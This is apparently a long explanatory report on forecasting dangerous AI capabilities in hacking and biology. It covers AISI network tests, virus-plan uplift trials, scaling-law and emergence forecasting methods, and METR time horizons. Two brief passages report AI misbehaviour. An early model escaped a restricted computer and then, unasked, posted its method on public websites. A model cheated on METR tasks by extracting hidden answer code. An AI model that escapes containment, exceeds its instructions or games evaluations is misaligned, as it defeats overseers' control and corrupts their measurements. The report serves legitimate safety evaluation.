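The earlier arithmetic for a 32-step task needs adjusting here, because an attacker who gets stuck can't try the later steps. Suppose a model has the same chance of success at every step and stops at its first failure. If the chance at each step is *p*, then

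average number of steps completed = *p* + *p*² + … + *p*³²,

and the chance of finishing is *p*³². An average of 16 steps corresponds to a *p* of about 0.953 and a 22% chance of finishing. An average of 22 corresponds to about 0.976 and 46%. On this simple model, Mythos Preview needed to be only about 2 percentage points more reliable at each step to go from 16 steps to 22. Both models finished less often than the formula predicts. That could be chance, since each made only ten attempts, or the last steps may be harder than the first.

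Results on AISI's other networks were less consistent. The early version of Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers that come before the industrial equipment. Epoch AI reports that the April version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. By July no other model had done so, including the newer Mythos 5. Opus 5 also failed at Cooling Tower but finished The Last Ones in 8 of 10 attempts. On a new network with some basic defenses, Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one step further than either Mythos model, but completed fewer steps on average. AISI judged the three models about equally capable of attacking a small company's network.

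These networks are easier targets than most real ones. Nobody defends them during the attack, there is no penalty for setting off alarms, and the model starts with access to the network. AI Security Institute researchers therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but they could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

### Better at finding flaws, or better funded?

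Mythos Preview's advance in finding vulnerabilities is much less certain than its advance in exploiting them. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to companies and open-source developers so that they could fix their software before similar models became widely available. Epoch AI found that reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 notable organizations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May.

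More searching finds more flaws even if the model is no better, and Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. If a model has a one in a thousand chance of finding a particular flaw on each run, it has about a 1% chance of finding it in ten runs and a 63% chance in a thousand.

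Earlier models were already good at finding security flaws. The security company AISLE claims that even some small, freely available models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because recognizing a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program. A more direct comparison comes from the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, who had already examined their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then reported five vulnerabilities, of which four were not real and one was minor. The lead maintainer said he saw "no evidence" that it found more advanced issues than the earlier tools had.

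Curl is one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, so a better model may have had little left to find there. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, thought Mythos Preview was as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. Epoch AI concludes that the model's main advantages in this work are probably fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws matter. These save human reviewers a lot of time, but they improve a skill that earlier models already had. Measuring the size of the advance would require giving the old and new models the same code and budget.

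### What Anthropic and the tests missed

Someone who followed AISI's test results would have expected models to get better at hacking in 2026, but such a large advance in exploits was harder to expect. AISI had been tracking rapid improvement since 2023. No model could complete its expert-level hacking exercises before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. But a month before Mythos Preview was announced, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and repairing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Mythos Preview was also 7 months ahead of the trend in Epoch AI's index. This means that progress sped up, not that a published forecast was wrong, because Epoch AI assembled the index two months after the announcement.

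Anthropic got some warning while the model was still in training. Early results suggested that it would be very capable in general, and the company spent 24 hours reviewing its behavior before letting staff use it widely on February 24. Testing then revealed how good it was at hacking. Anthropic decided to offer the model only to selected partners, and the public learned of its hacking ability before most people could use it.

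Anthropic admits, however, that it did not know how much risk the early versions posed when it first gave them to its staff. Its automated behavior tests couldn't properly imitate long sessions on networked computers, where the worst incidents happened. In one test, a researcher had a simulated user ask an early version to break out of a restricted computer and send a message. It succeeded, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked to.

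Many of the standard hacking tests had also become too easy. Mythos Preview solved every problem that Anthropic gave it from Cybench, a set of exercises from hacking competitions, and a perfect score can't show how much more a model can do. For the same reason, GPT-5.5 and the April version of Mythos Preview at first had similar benchmark scores. The difference became clear after researchers released ExploitBench and ExploitGym, about a month after the announcement. Anthropic had discovered the skill sooner by having the model look for unknown flaws in real software.

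Even the harder tests may understate what a model can do. AISI limited each attempt on its networks to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit. The original Firefox test missed some of the skill of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, which surprisingly did better after Anthropic removed the two most promising flaws. From a few of its attempts, Anthropic's researchers suspect that Sonnet had recognized these flaws as the best candidates and then used up its effort on them without success. Without them, it explored the others and got further.

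### Better plans for making a virus

In biology, models have improved more gradually, at least in the work that Anthropic has tested most carefully. For the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons to write a complete laboratory plan for producing a virus that is difficult to make, using a method scientists have already published. The participants had 16 hours, and graders checked each plan for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

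| Who wrote the plan | Plans | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 critical failures would be notable, and no group came close. Even the best plan had two. The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a group of six who had only the internet. But the groups were small, and those with Opus 4.5 did better than those with the newer Opus 4.6, possibly because they could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. Over three models, the average fell from 5.6 to 4.3, a much smaller change than the jump in Firefox exploits. Mythos Preview did about as well alone as with a biologist, so these biologists apparently could not correct many of its mistakes.

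As with the 32-step task, steady progress on this test could still lead to a sudden first success. If the 18 possible failures were independent and equally likely, a plan would have a 0.7% chance of containing none when plans average 4.3 failures, and a 15% chance when they average 1.8. Real failures are surely not independent, so these figures are only rough.

More than a dozen experts in virology, immunology and related fields also put questions to the model. They rated how much it would help someone on a scale from 0 to 4, and the median was 2, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4. The experts found it very good at summarizing research from several fields at once, but it tended to suggest complicated methods over simple ones, presented guesses as confidently as established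 facts, and elaborated on a user's bad idea without objecting. Several thought it helped most in the areas they knew least about, but one pointed out that people are also worst at noticing mistakes in those areas.

The model did better on some narrower problems. It was the first to nearly match leading experts at both predicting and designing biological sequences that work better, given a small amount of experimental data. But it did worse than both Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 on another test, so a model's biological skills do not all improve together.

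### From the plan to the laboratory

Anthropic notes that a large gap would remain between having a perfect written plan and carrying it out, because the procedure is difficult even for experts. In a randomized trial by Hong and colleagues, 153 people worked in a real laboratory, some with help from mid-2025 language models and some without. Of those with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

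The result gives no sign that the models helped people finish. But the percentages are consistent with 4 people out of 77 finishing in one group and 5 out of 76 in the other, a difference of only one person. A standard statistical calculation shows that such numbers are compatible with models nearly tripling people's chances of finishing or cutting them by more than three quarters. The trial is therefore good evidence that models did not make the work easy, but it only weakly supports the conclusion that they made no difference.

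A model that does well on written questions might still not help a beginner much in the laboratory. A written question includes the relevant facts, but a beginner whose cells have died may not know which ones matter, or may describe them wrongly to the model. The model can't see or feel what the beginner's hands are doing. Some skills take practice however good the instructions are, and slow experiments leave little time for that practice.

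The benefit of a better plan also depends on who uses it. As a rough model,

chance of success = chance that the plan is right × chance of carrying out a right plan.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model raises the chance of having a right plan from 20% to 80%. For a beginner with a 5% chance of carrying out a right plan, the overall chance of success rises from 1% to 4%, while for a trained team with a 50% chance it rises from 10% to 40%. A model could therefore be of little use to most beginners and still help a skilled group a great deal, and a trial with beginners would not show this.

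Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5 in June fits this pattern. The company judged that the model did not reach its threshold for help with novel biological or chemical weapons, but called this a "much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help attackers who already have ample resources. The models in the laboratory trial were about a year old by then. Laboratory trials with people take far longer to run than written tests, so evidence about practical help tends to describe models that developers have already replaced. Anthropic has not waited for such evidence before restricting access. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, about a later model in the series, gives that model's abilities in both hacking and biology research as the reason for limiting it to organizations the company has vetted.

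## Predicting a skill from smaller or unfinished models

Anthropic learned how good Mythos Preview was at hacking by testing the model itself. A forecast from smaller models, or from early checkpoints of the same model, would give a developer more time to prepare. Researchers have tried several forecasting methods, which tend to work well when small models already show a trace of the skill and much less well when they show none, as in premise 4.

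### From loss to a test score

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss or score to its size, data or training compute. For loss, researchers commonly use

*L*(*C*) = *a* × *C*^*b* + *c*,

where *C* is training compute. A developer trains several small models by the same method, measures their losses, and has a computer find the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that fit best. The exponent *b* is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant *c* is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used, since even a perfect model couldn't guess every next word. Suppose the fit gives *a* = 2, *b* = −0.1 and *c* = 1.5, counting the smallest run as one unit of compute. Runs of 1, 10 and 100 units then have losses of 3.50, 3.09 and 2.76, and the formula predicts 2.30 for a run of 10,000 units.

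OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast over about that distance. OpenAI fitted the formula to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any results from it, the company very accurately predicted the model's final loss on a collection of its own code that was not in the training data.

A loss of 2.30 doesn't tell anyone whether a model can write a working program. OpenAI therefore also forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems in Python, from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. It used the formula

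−(average of log pass rate) = *α* × *C*^−*k*,

where the pass rate is the share of tries that solve a problem. Because of the logarithm, an improvement from one success in 1,000 tries to one in 100 counts as much as an improvement from one in ten to certain success. The rare successes of small models therefore contribute to the trend.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and recorded its predictions for GPT-4 before training finished. The prediction for the third easiest group was very accurate. Predictions for the other five groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

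The formula works only for problems that the small models solve at least occasionally, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. A new dangerous skill would probably look more like the 15 problems that OpenAI left out. The company also admitted that some capabilities were still hard to predict. For example, one test measures whether a model judges a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Among smaller models, scores had fallen as model size increased, but GPT-4 did well.

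Other researchers predict a score from loss in two steps. They first predict the larger model's loss, then convert it into a score with a second formula, such as

score = *p* × e^(*q* × perplexity) + *r*,

where perplexity is calculated from the loss, and *p*, *q* and *r* come from fitting the scores of smaller models. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often the second step works. They went back to 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, and found that scores followed a smooth, predictable curve on only 18 of them, or 39%. On some of the others, models got worse as their loss improved, or got better and then worse. Some scores had no trend or were too noisy to show one, and some stayed flat and then rose steeply.

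The choice of text for measuring loss also mattered. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, by their scores on a question-answering task. The RedPajama models seemed to reach good scores sooner when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models seemed to do so when it was measured on computer code. Even on the same test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which used more answer choices.

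Some of these failures may be avoidable. In one study, scores on a reading test seemed to have no trend, but only because the models' losses were too similar to reveal it. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice and expect that better techniques might help. OpenAI had made its task easier by training all its models consistently and choosing problems that small models could sometimes solve. Still, a developer who wants to forecast a dangerous skill can't know in advance whether it is among the 39%.

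### Fits across many public models

Training a series of models to make a forecast is expensive, so Ruan and colleagues used about 100 models that other people had already trained. No single formula based on compute fits them all, because some developers train much more capable models with the same compute. Ruan and colleagues therefore replaced compute with three factors that explain nearly all the variation in benchmark scores.

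They first calculated each model's three factors as weighted sums of its standard benchmark scores. They then fitted a formula for the score on a harder task:

score = sigmoid(*w*₁ × factor 1 + *w*₂ × factor 2 + *w*₃ × factor 3 + constant).

Within one developer's series of models, the factors rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. A developer can therefore estimate the factors for a larger model in its own series and use them to predict that model's score on the harder task.

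To test this, Ruan and colleagues fitted the formula to 47 weaker models and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. They included four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, such as answering questions in Persian. With this many models, the apparent jumps were smooth S-shaped curves. The researchers could often use models that did only slightly better than chance to predict where a curve would steepen. Predictions based on compute alone were much worse.

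They also published their formulas in May 2024 and waited for new models. By September they had results for 20, including Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model far larger than those in the original fit, and the predictions were accurate for these too. In a separate test, they used weaker models to predict GPT-4's scores on two collections of tasks that require many actions in a row. The formula gave a lot of weight to programming ability.

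The method needs scores on the harder task from a range of weaker models, some of which must do at least slightly better than chance. Using 12 well-chosen models worked nearly as well as using all 47. A developer could get these scores for an automated hacking test, but not for a laboratory trial that takes months and involves dozens of people.

### Fine-tuning small models to show a skill early

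If every existing model scores at chance, there is no trend to extend. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to create one by fine-tuning small models on the task itself. The fine-tuned models started to beat chance at a higher loss, and so earlier in pre-training, than with ordinary prompts. The more fine-tuning examples the researchers used, the earlier this happened.

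They described a model's score as

score = *A* × max(*E* − loss, 0) + *B*,

which is flat at *B* until the loss falls to *E* and then rises in a straight line. They measured how *E* changed with *D*, the number of fine-tuning examples, and fitted

*E*(*D*) = *k* × (log *D*)^*α* + *C*.

Setting *D* to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt gives the loss at which a model without fine-tuning should begin to succeed. The scaling law for loss then gives the compute or model size needed to reach that loss.

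Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tasks, the predicted starting point was within 0.1 of the true loss. They then removed the later checkpoints to find out how early they could have made the forecast. The forecast worked with about a quarter of the compute that the first successful model needed on a broad knowledge test and a set of school mathematics problems, and with about half on tests of common sense and grammar.

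Four times the compute is a fairly short range for a forecast. GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition came between two models that differed in size by a factor of more than 13, and their compute differed by the same factor if both trained on the same amount of text. OpenAI's coding forecast covered a factor of 1,000 in compute, but it started from problems that small models could already solve sometimes.

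Snell and colleagues also tried a harder coding benchmark, on which Meta's Llama 2 models solved almost no problems. They predicted that the models would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this prediction, because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion.

The method uses loss to predict when a skill begins, but the findings of Lourie and colleagues and the Qwen2.5 experiment on random starts weaken the case for doing so. Baherwani and colleagues trained small models on the random-bits task and found that models with different random starts learned its parts in different orders. A forecast based on one run's checkpoints may therefore be partly specific to that run. To find out how much, a developer would have to repeat the run several times.

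To forecast a dangerous skill, the developer needs good examples of the dangerous task for fine-tuning, and the resulting small model may have some of the skill. Snell and colleagues add that fine-tuning may be less effective when a task combines many different skills, as a long attack on a network does. They also don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up learning or only exposes something that the small model had already learned. If it only exposes existing learning, the small model already had the skill undetected, and the forecast is really a better test for skills that the model already has.

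### Measuring very small success rates

A score of zero often means only that the test was too short. Suppose a model succeeds at a task once in 10,000 tries on average, and each try is independent. Then

chance of no success in *n* tries = 0.9999^*n*.

| Tries | Chance of no success | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 5% | 95% |

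By the same arithmetic, a model that fails in all of *n* tries could still have a true success rate as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at the usual 95% confidence. A hundred straight failures therefore rule out only rates above roughly 3%.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, based a forecast on such measurements. They let a model try each question until it had succeeded once or twice, up to a limit of 100,000 tries, then divided the number of successes by the number of tries. They trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and fitted the formula

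success rate = e^(−*c* × *N*^−*α*),

where *N* is the number of parameters, to all but the largest. A model that looks hopeless on an ordinary test can then still supply a point on the curve. These were their predictions for the largest model when they fitted each question separately and averaged the results:

| Test | Predicted success rate | Actual success rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, models trained mainly on code | 5.987% | 5.990% | −0.05% |
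| Programming, models trained on code and other text | 4.402% | 4.279% | +3% |
| Working out dates | 0.352% | 0.346% | +2% |
| Guessing films from emoji | 0.311% | 0.261% | +19% |

Hu and colleagues emphasize the first of the four results, which is the best, but the others are also good. The predictions extended only a short way beyond the smaller models. The largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest, and because the researchers increased the training text in proportion, it used about 2.6 times the compute.

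Hu and colleagues also studied eight tasks in which a model has to pick up an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five of them, success rates rose faster with size than the formula allows. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 tries, which left too few data points to tell. The number of steps in a task can't explain the acceleration, because they proved that if each step follows the formula, the hardest step eventually slows progress on the whole task. They suggest that a network may contain two ways of doing a task, and the one that is weaker in small models may improve faster with size and take over. This explanation fits their curves reasonably well, but they didn't use it to make a forecast. If they're right, a developer who extends the trend from small models will sometimes underestimate a large model's ability, even with very precise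 measurements.

A forecast also depends on how many tries the user makes. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fits a similar formula to the chance of solving school mathematics problems at least once in *k* tries. The fitted constants change greatly with *k*, one of them by about four orders of magnitude. A forecast for a single try therefore can't replace a forecast for an attacker who can make a thousand.

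Counting rare successes is practical only when a computer can check the answers, as it can for software flaws. Even then, it may be expensive. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost nearly $20 per run, so 30,000 runs would cost almost $600,000. If the answers were plans to make a virus, experts would have to read and grade all 30,000. The method also doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, because a 25% chance of guessing correctly hides a success rate of one in 10,000.

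### From a thousand prompts to a hundred thousand

A finished model can also surprise its developer because so many people use it. Developers test a model on hundreds or thousands of prompts, while the public may send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from a small test which behaviors would appear over a much larger number of prompts.

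The researchers first estimate, for each test prompt, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behavior. Even a tiny probability is more informative than a single refusal. They then take the ten prompts with the highest probabilities and fit a straight line between −log(−log *p*) and the logarithm of how rare such a prompt is. Extending the line gives an estimate of the highest probability in a larger set. In an invented example, the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of about 1 in 3,000 and the worst of 1,000 has one of 1.8%, so −log *p* has halved from 8 to 4. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in prompts, the worst of 10,000 has a probability of about 14%, and the worst of 100,000 about 37%.

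Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, their estimate of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases, compared with 72% across all their test sizes. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time, while a simpler method that assumed a standard bell curve was too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are worse than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

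In most of these experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, which is quick to calculate but only a rough stand-in for useful instructions. Their forecasts were also fairly accurate in a smaller experiment that searched full answers for a keyword. They also found that the total risk can be high even if no single prompt is very likely to produce a harmful answer. If the probability is 1 in 100,000 per prompt, 500,000 prompts have a 99% chance of producing at least one harmful answer.

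These forecasts concern one model, and they assume that the public's prompts are similar to the test prompts. Attackers who learn from their failures will violate that assumption. Many of the harmful answers also come from a model that has the knowledge but usually refuses to give it, so the method is better at finding undetected behavior than at predicting what the next model can do.

### Warning signs inside the network

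For some simple skills, researchers know which part of the network has to develop first. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, used this to predict when a model would form induction heads, which let it continue a repeated sequence. These heads need information about which token came before which, and this comes from another head that attends to the previous token and usually forms first.

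Howe trained 30 small two-layer networks on an artificial language, differing only in their random starts. During training he measured how strongly any head in the first layer attended to the previous token, and raised an alarm when this score reached 0.10. The networks learned to copy repeated sequences in almost exactly the same order as their alarms came, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The alarm typically came 975 training steps before the skill, or about 15% of the training up to that point. An alarm based on loss ranked the runs just as well, but typically came only 50 steps before the skill.

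An alarm should also stay silent when the skill will not appear. To test this, Howe trained another 15 networks that could not learn the skill, either because their text contained no repeated sequences or because they had only one layer. None of them set off the alarm. Before testing new runs, he fixed the rule that the skill would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. This prediction was correct for all 10 wider networks trained on text with sparser repetition, and for 9 of 10 networks trained on a different artificial language.

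Howe next tested whether the rule would give false alarms. He made a language in which attending to the previous token is useful in itself, and blocked ten networks from learning to copy. All ten set off the alarm. He removed these false alarms by also requiring an early sign of copying in the network's output, and the combined signal still came well before the skill. The fixed delay of 825 to 1,125 steps did not hold when he halved the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. The gap between alarm and skill became about 2.3 times as long. Multiplying the time of the alarm by about 1.19 to predict when the skill would appear worked better across 80 runs, and this rule passed a further blind test on five runs.

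This is an impressive amount of checking, especially of false alarms. But the paper is a single-author preprint, and all the forecasts concern one simple skill in toy models. The original 30 networks also learned the skill around the same time, between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so even guessing about 6,500 for every network would have been off by less than 1,000 steps. Howe also found that the early sign came before the skill in three families of public models, but there was only one run per design, which wasn't enough to test the timing.

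Above all, the method needs a known mechanism, and nobody has identified a head or set of heads that must form before a model can exploit a software flaw. Howe also points out that developers of the largest models usually have a single training run and no matching runs with the skill blocked, so they could not measure false alarms.

### Judging new models by how they solve easy problems

Models' abilities are harder to compare and forecast when the models score nearly full marks on the tests shared across generations. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), from researchers at LASR Labs, the AI Security Institute and elsewhere, tries to get more information from such tests by looking at how models solve the problems.

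The researchers used transcripts, which record a model's reasoning, messages and use of tools. They included only transcripts with correct answers to problems that the best older models had solved. Another language model compared transcripts in pairs and judged which came from the more capable model. Because the researchers already knew how well the older models did on harder problems, they could use these judgments to estimate how well the new ones would do. For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for the assumption that each new model was only as good as the average older one. The error was 5.3 times smaller, but that assumption is a weak baseline because new models are usually better than old ones.

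The method did best in programming and hacking, the only two of the four fields where its advantage was statistically significant. In hacking, hiding either the reasoning or the use of tools roughly quadrupled the error. Companies often hide their models' reasoning. The researchers tested six closed models, only on programming, and the method still beat the simple assumption for all six.

The method failed badly in mathematics in early 2025, when reasoning models arrived. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. The average squared error was 0.24 for three new models without this training and 6.20 for five with it. The method underestimated the reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Under the formula behind Epoch AI's index, with a slope of 1, a model underestimated by that much would score about 89% to 95% on a test where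 the forecast was 50%.

The error may have come from the judge misreading the long reasoning, so the researchers hid the reasoning. The error fell only to 3.37. The remaining text of a correct answer to an easy problem apparently didn't indicate how much better these models were at hard problems.

### Why a new training method breaks the fit

All these methods fit a relationship to past models and depend on it holding for the next one. In a scaling law, for example, the constants *a*, *b* and *c* summarize the effects of the training text, the network's design and the training procedure. A model moves along the same curve when only the compute changes, but a change in the training procedure can move it to a different curve, and the old models provide no information about where that curve lies.

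Suppose a forecast correctly gives the next model a 90% chance of success on each try at a step in the 32-step task. Without retries, the model will finish the task 3% of the time, but if reinforcement learning teaches it to notice a failed step and retry it once, it will finish 72% of the time.

| Forecast based on | Longest distance tested | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Loss and coding scores of small models | 10,000 times the compute for loss, 1,000 times for coding | How compute turns into loss or success |
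| Scores of many public models | From models no larger in compute than the smallest Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 405B | How standard benchmark scores relate to the skill |
| Fine-tuned small models | 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute | The loss at which the skill begins |
| Very small success rates | About 2.6 times the compute | How fast success improves with size |
| Rare answers from one model | Up to about 1,000 times as many prompts | The model and the kind of prompts |
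| A precursor inside the network | About the last sixth of the training before the skill appears | The mechanism behind the skill |
| Transcripts of easy problems | About half a year of new models | How ability shows in the written solution |

Reinforcement learning can disturb most of these relationships. It can improve a model's success at a task without lowering the pre-training loss that a developer used for the forecast. It can raise scores in mathematics and programming more than in other fields, which changes how one benchmark relates to another. It can also quickly make a rare success common, since even one success in 10,000 tries gives the training something to reward. The successful check on public models in 2024 doesn't show how accurate that method would be after such changes, because its formulas were fitted to models that hadn't yet had any post-training.

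A developer can respond by applying the new training method to a series of small models and fitting the formulas again. Outsiders usually can't, because companies don't publish enough about their methods, as the dispute over Mythos Preview's training shows. Even for the developer, this works only if the method has a similar effect on models of every size. But early fine-tuning on written instructions made small models worse and a large one better, so a forecast based on the small models would have wrongly predicted that the large one would get worse.

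## Predicting dangerous capabilities from trends and expert judgement

Outsiders usually don't know enough about a company's training methods to predict its next model's capabilities from those of smaller models, but they can plot past models' results against their release dates and extend the line. A trend over several years already includes the effects of earlier changes in training, so another change won't necessarily end the trend.

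### From task length to time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how this works. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. The model then attempts each task six times. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR fits the results to a curve based on the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

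chance of success = sigmoid(slope × log₂(horizon ÷ human time)).

If a task takes a person exactly as long as the horizon, the logarithm is zero and the model succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task reduces the odds of success by the same factor, whether the task grows from 10 minutes to 20 or from 10 hours to 20.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) recorded that when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR put its 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% time horizon at 25 minutes. These two figures are enough to calculate the rest of the curve relating task length to success rate.

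| Time the task takes a person | GPT-5's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour 9 minutes | 64% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours 34 minutes | 36% |
| 9 hours 8 minutes | 24% |

The model can therefore sometimes succeed at tasks longer than its horizon. If GPT-5 had a 24% chance on every attempt at every 9-hour task, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, retrying helps less. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

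To forecast with time horizons, METR and others estimate how long the best models' horizon takes to double. Then

future horizon = present horizon × 2^(time elapsed ÷ doubling time).

A small disagreement about the doubling time soon becomes a large one about the forecast. Starting from a horizon of 3 hours, the formula gives:

| Doubling time | After six months | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (about 7 months) | 5.7 hours | 10.9 hours |
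| 4 months | 8.5 hours | 24 hours |
| 89 days | 12.4 hours | 51 hours |

### METR's figures and their limits

The longest and shortest of these doubling times both come from METR's data. In January, METR (2026) reported a doubling time of 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. A forecaster has to decide how much of the past is still relevant, because the full record includes more models but progress has been faster in recent years.

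The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, GPT-5's measured 50% horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, mainly because of the new tasks.

Even with the larger set, METR's best estimate of the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 5.3 hours, with a probable range of 2.8 to 12.2 hours. At the fastest of METR's rates, models would take about six months to go from the bottom of that range to the top. Long tasks are the main difficulty. METR had 31 tasks that would take a person 8 hours or more, but only five had times from people who had completed them. METR used estimates for the others. Proper timing is expensive, since having two people each do 50 tasks of 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of skilled work.

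Models then got too good for the test to measure reliably. Lee (2026) reported a range of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart on May 8, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If a model succeeds at nearly every task in the set, many different curves fit its results about equally well, and they reach 50% success at very different task lengths.

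Cheating was another problem when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June. METR (2026) caught it cheating more often than any other public model tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored such attempts.

In November, METR published new results on much longer tasks than before in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months and that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

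This gives a check on the earlier trend. GPT-6 Astra came out a little over nine months after Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 5.3 hours. A doubling time of 7 months would have predicted a horizon of about 15 hours for GPT-6 Astra, 4 months about 27 hours, and 89 days about 48 hours. If a working week means 40 hours at the usual 50% success rate, the two faster trends predicted the result well, and the long-run average of 7 months gave a figure that was much too low. The check is rough because METR changed its tasks between the two measurements.

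### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR chose most of its original tasks so that a computer could check the answers. Its new set includes some tasks that require judgment, and models did much worse on these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

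The technology writer Ramez Naam argues more broadly, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate how long a task AI can do in real research, and that the error is growing. He relies on figures that companies have published about their own work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the share of research tasks its agents completed rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of 4 to 8 hours.

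A curve like METR's, fitted roughly to these four figures, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. Both are far below a working week, but the horizon still doubles about every five months. The 80% horizon on the same curves rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, which supports Naam. This second result is weaker because it extends the curves to much shorter tasks than those OpenAI reported. The tasks may also have become harder. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, relays OpenAI's warning that its staff may have changed what they ask agents to do as the models improved.

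The direction of METR's trend has therefore been a better guide than its level. Someone who takes "a working week" to apply to all work will expect far too much of current models. The objection is weaker for hacking than for laboratory biology, because a computer can more easily check whether a hack has worked.

### The trend in hacking

AISI applies the same method to hacking, using an 80% success rate. Its tasks are self-contained exercises, such as finding a weakness in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. Experts were timed on more than a third of the tasks, and AISI relies on expert estimates of how long the rest would take.

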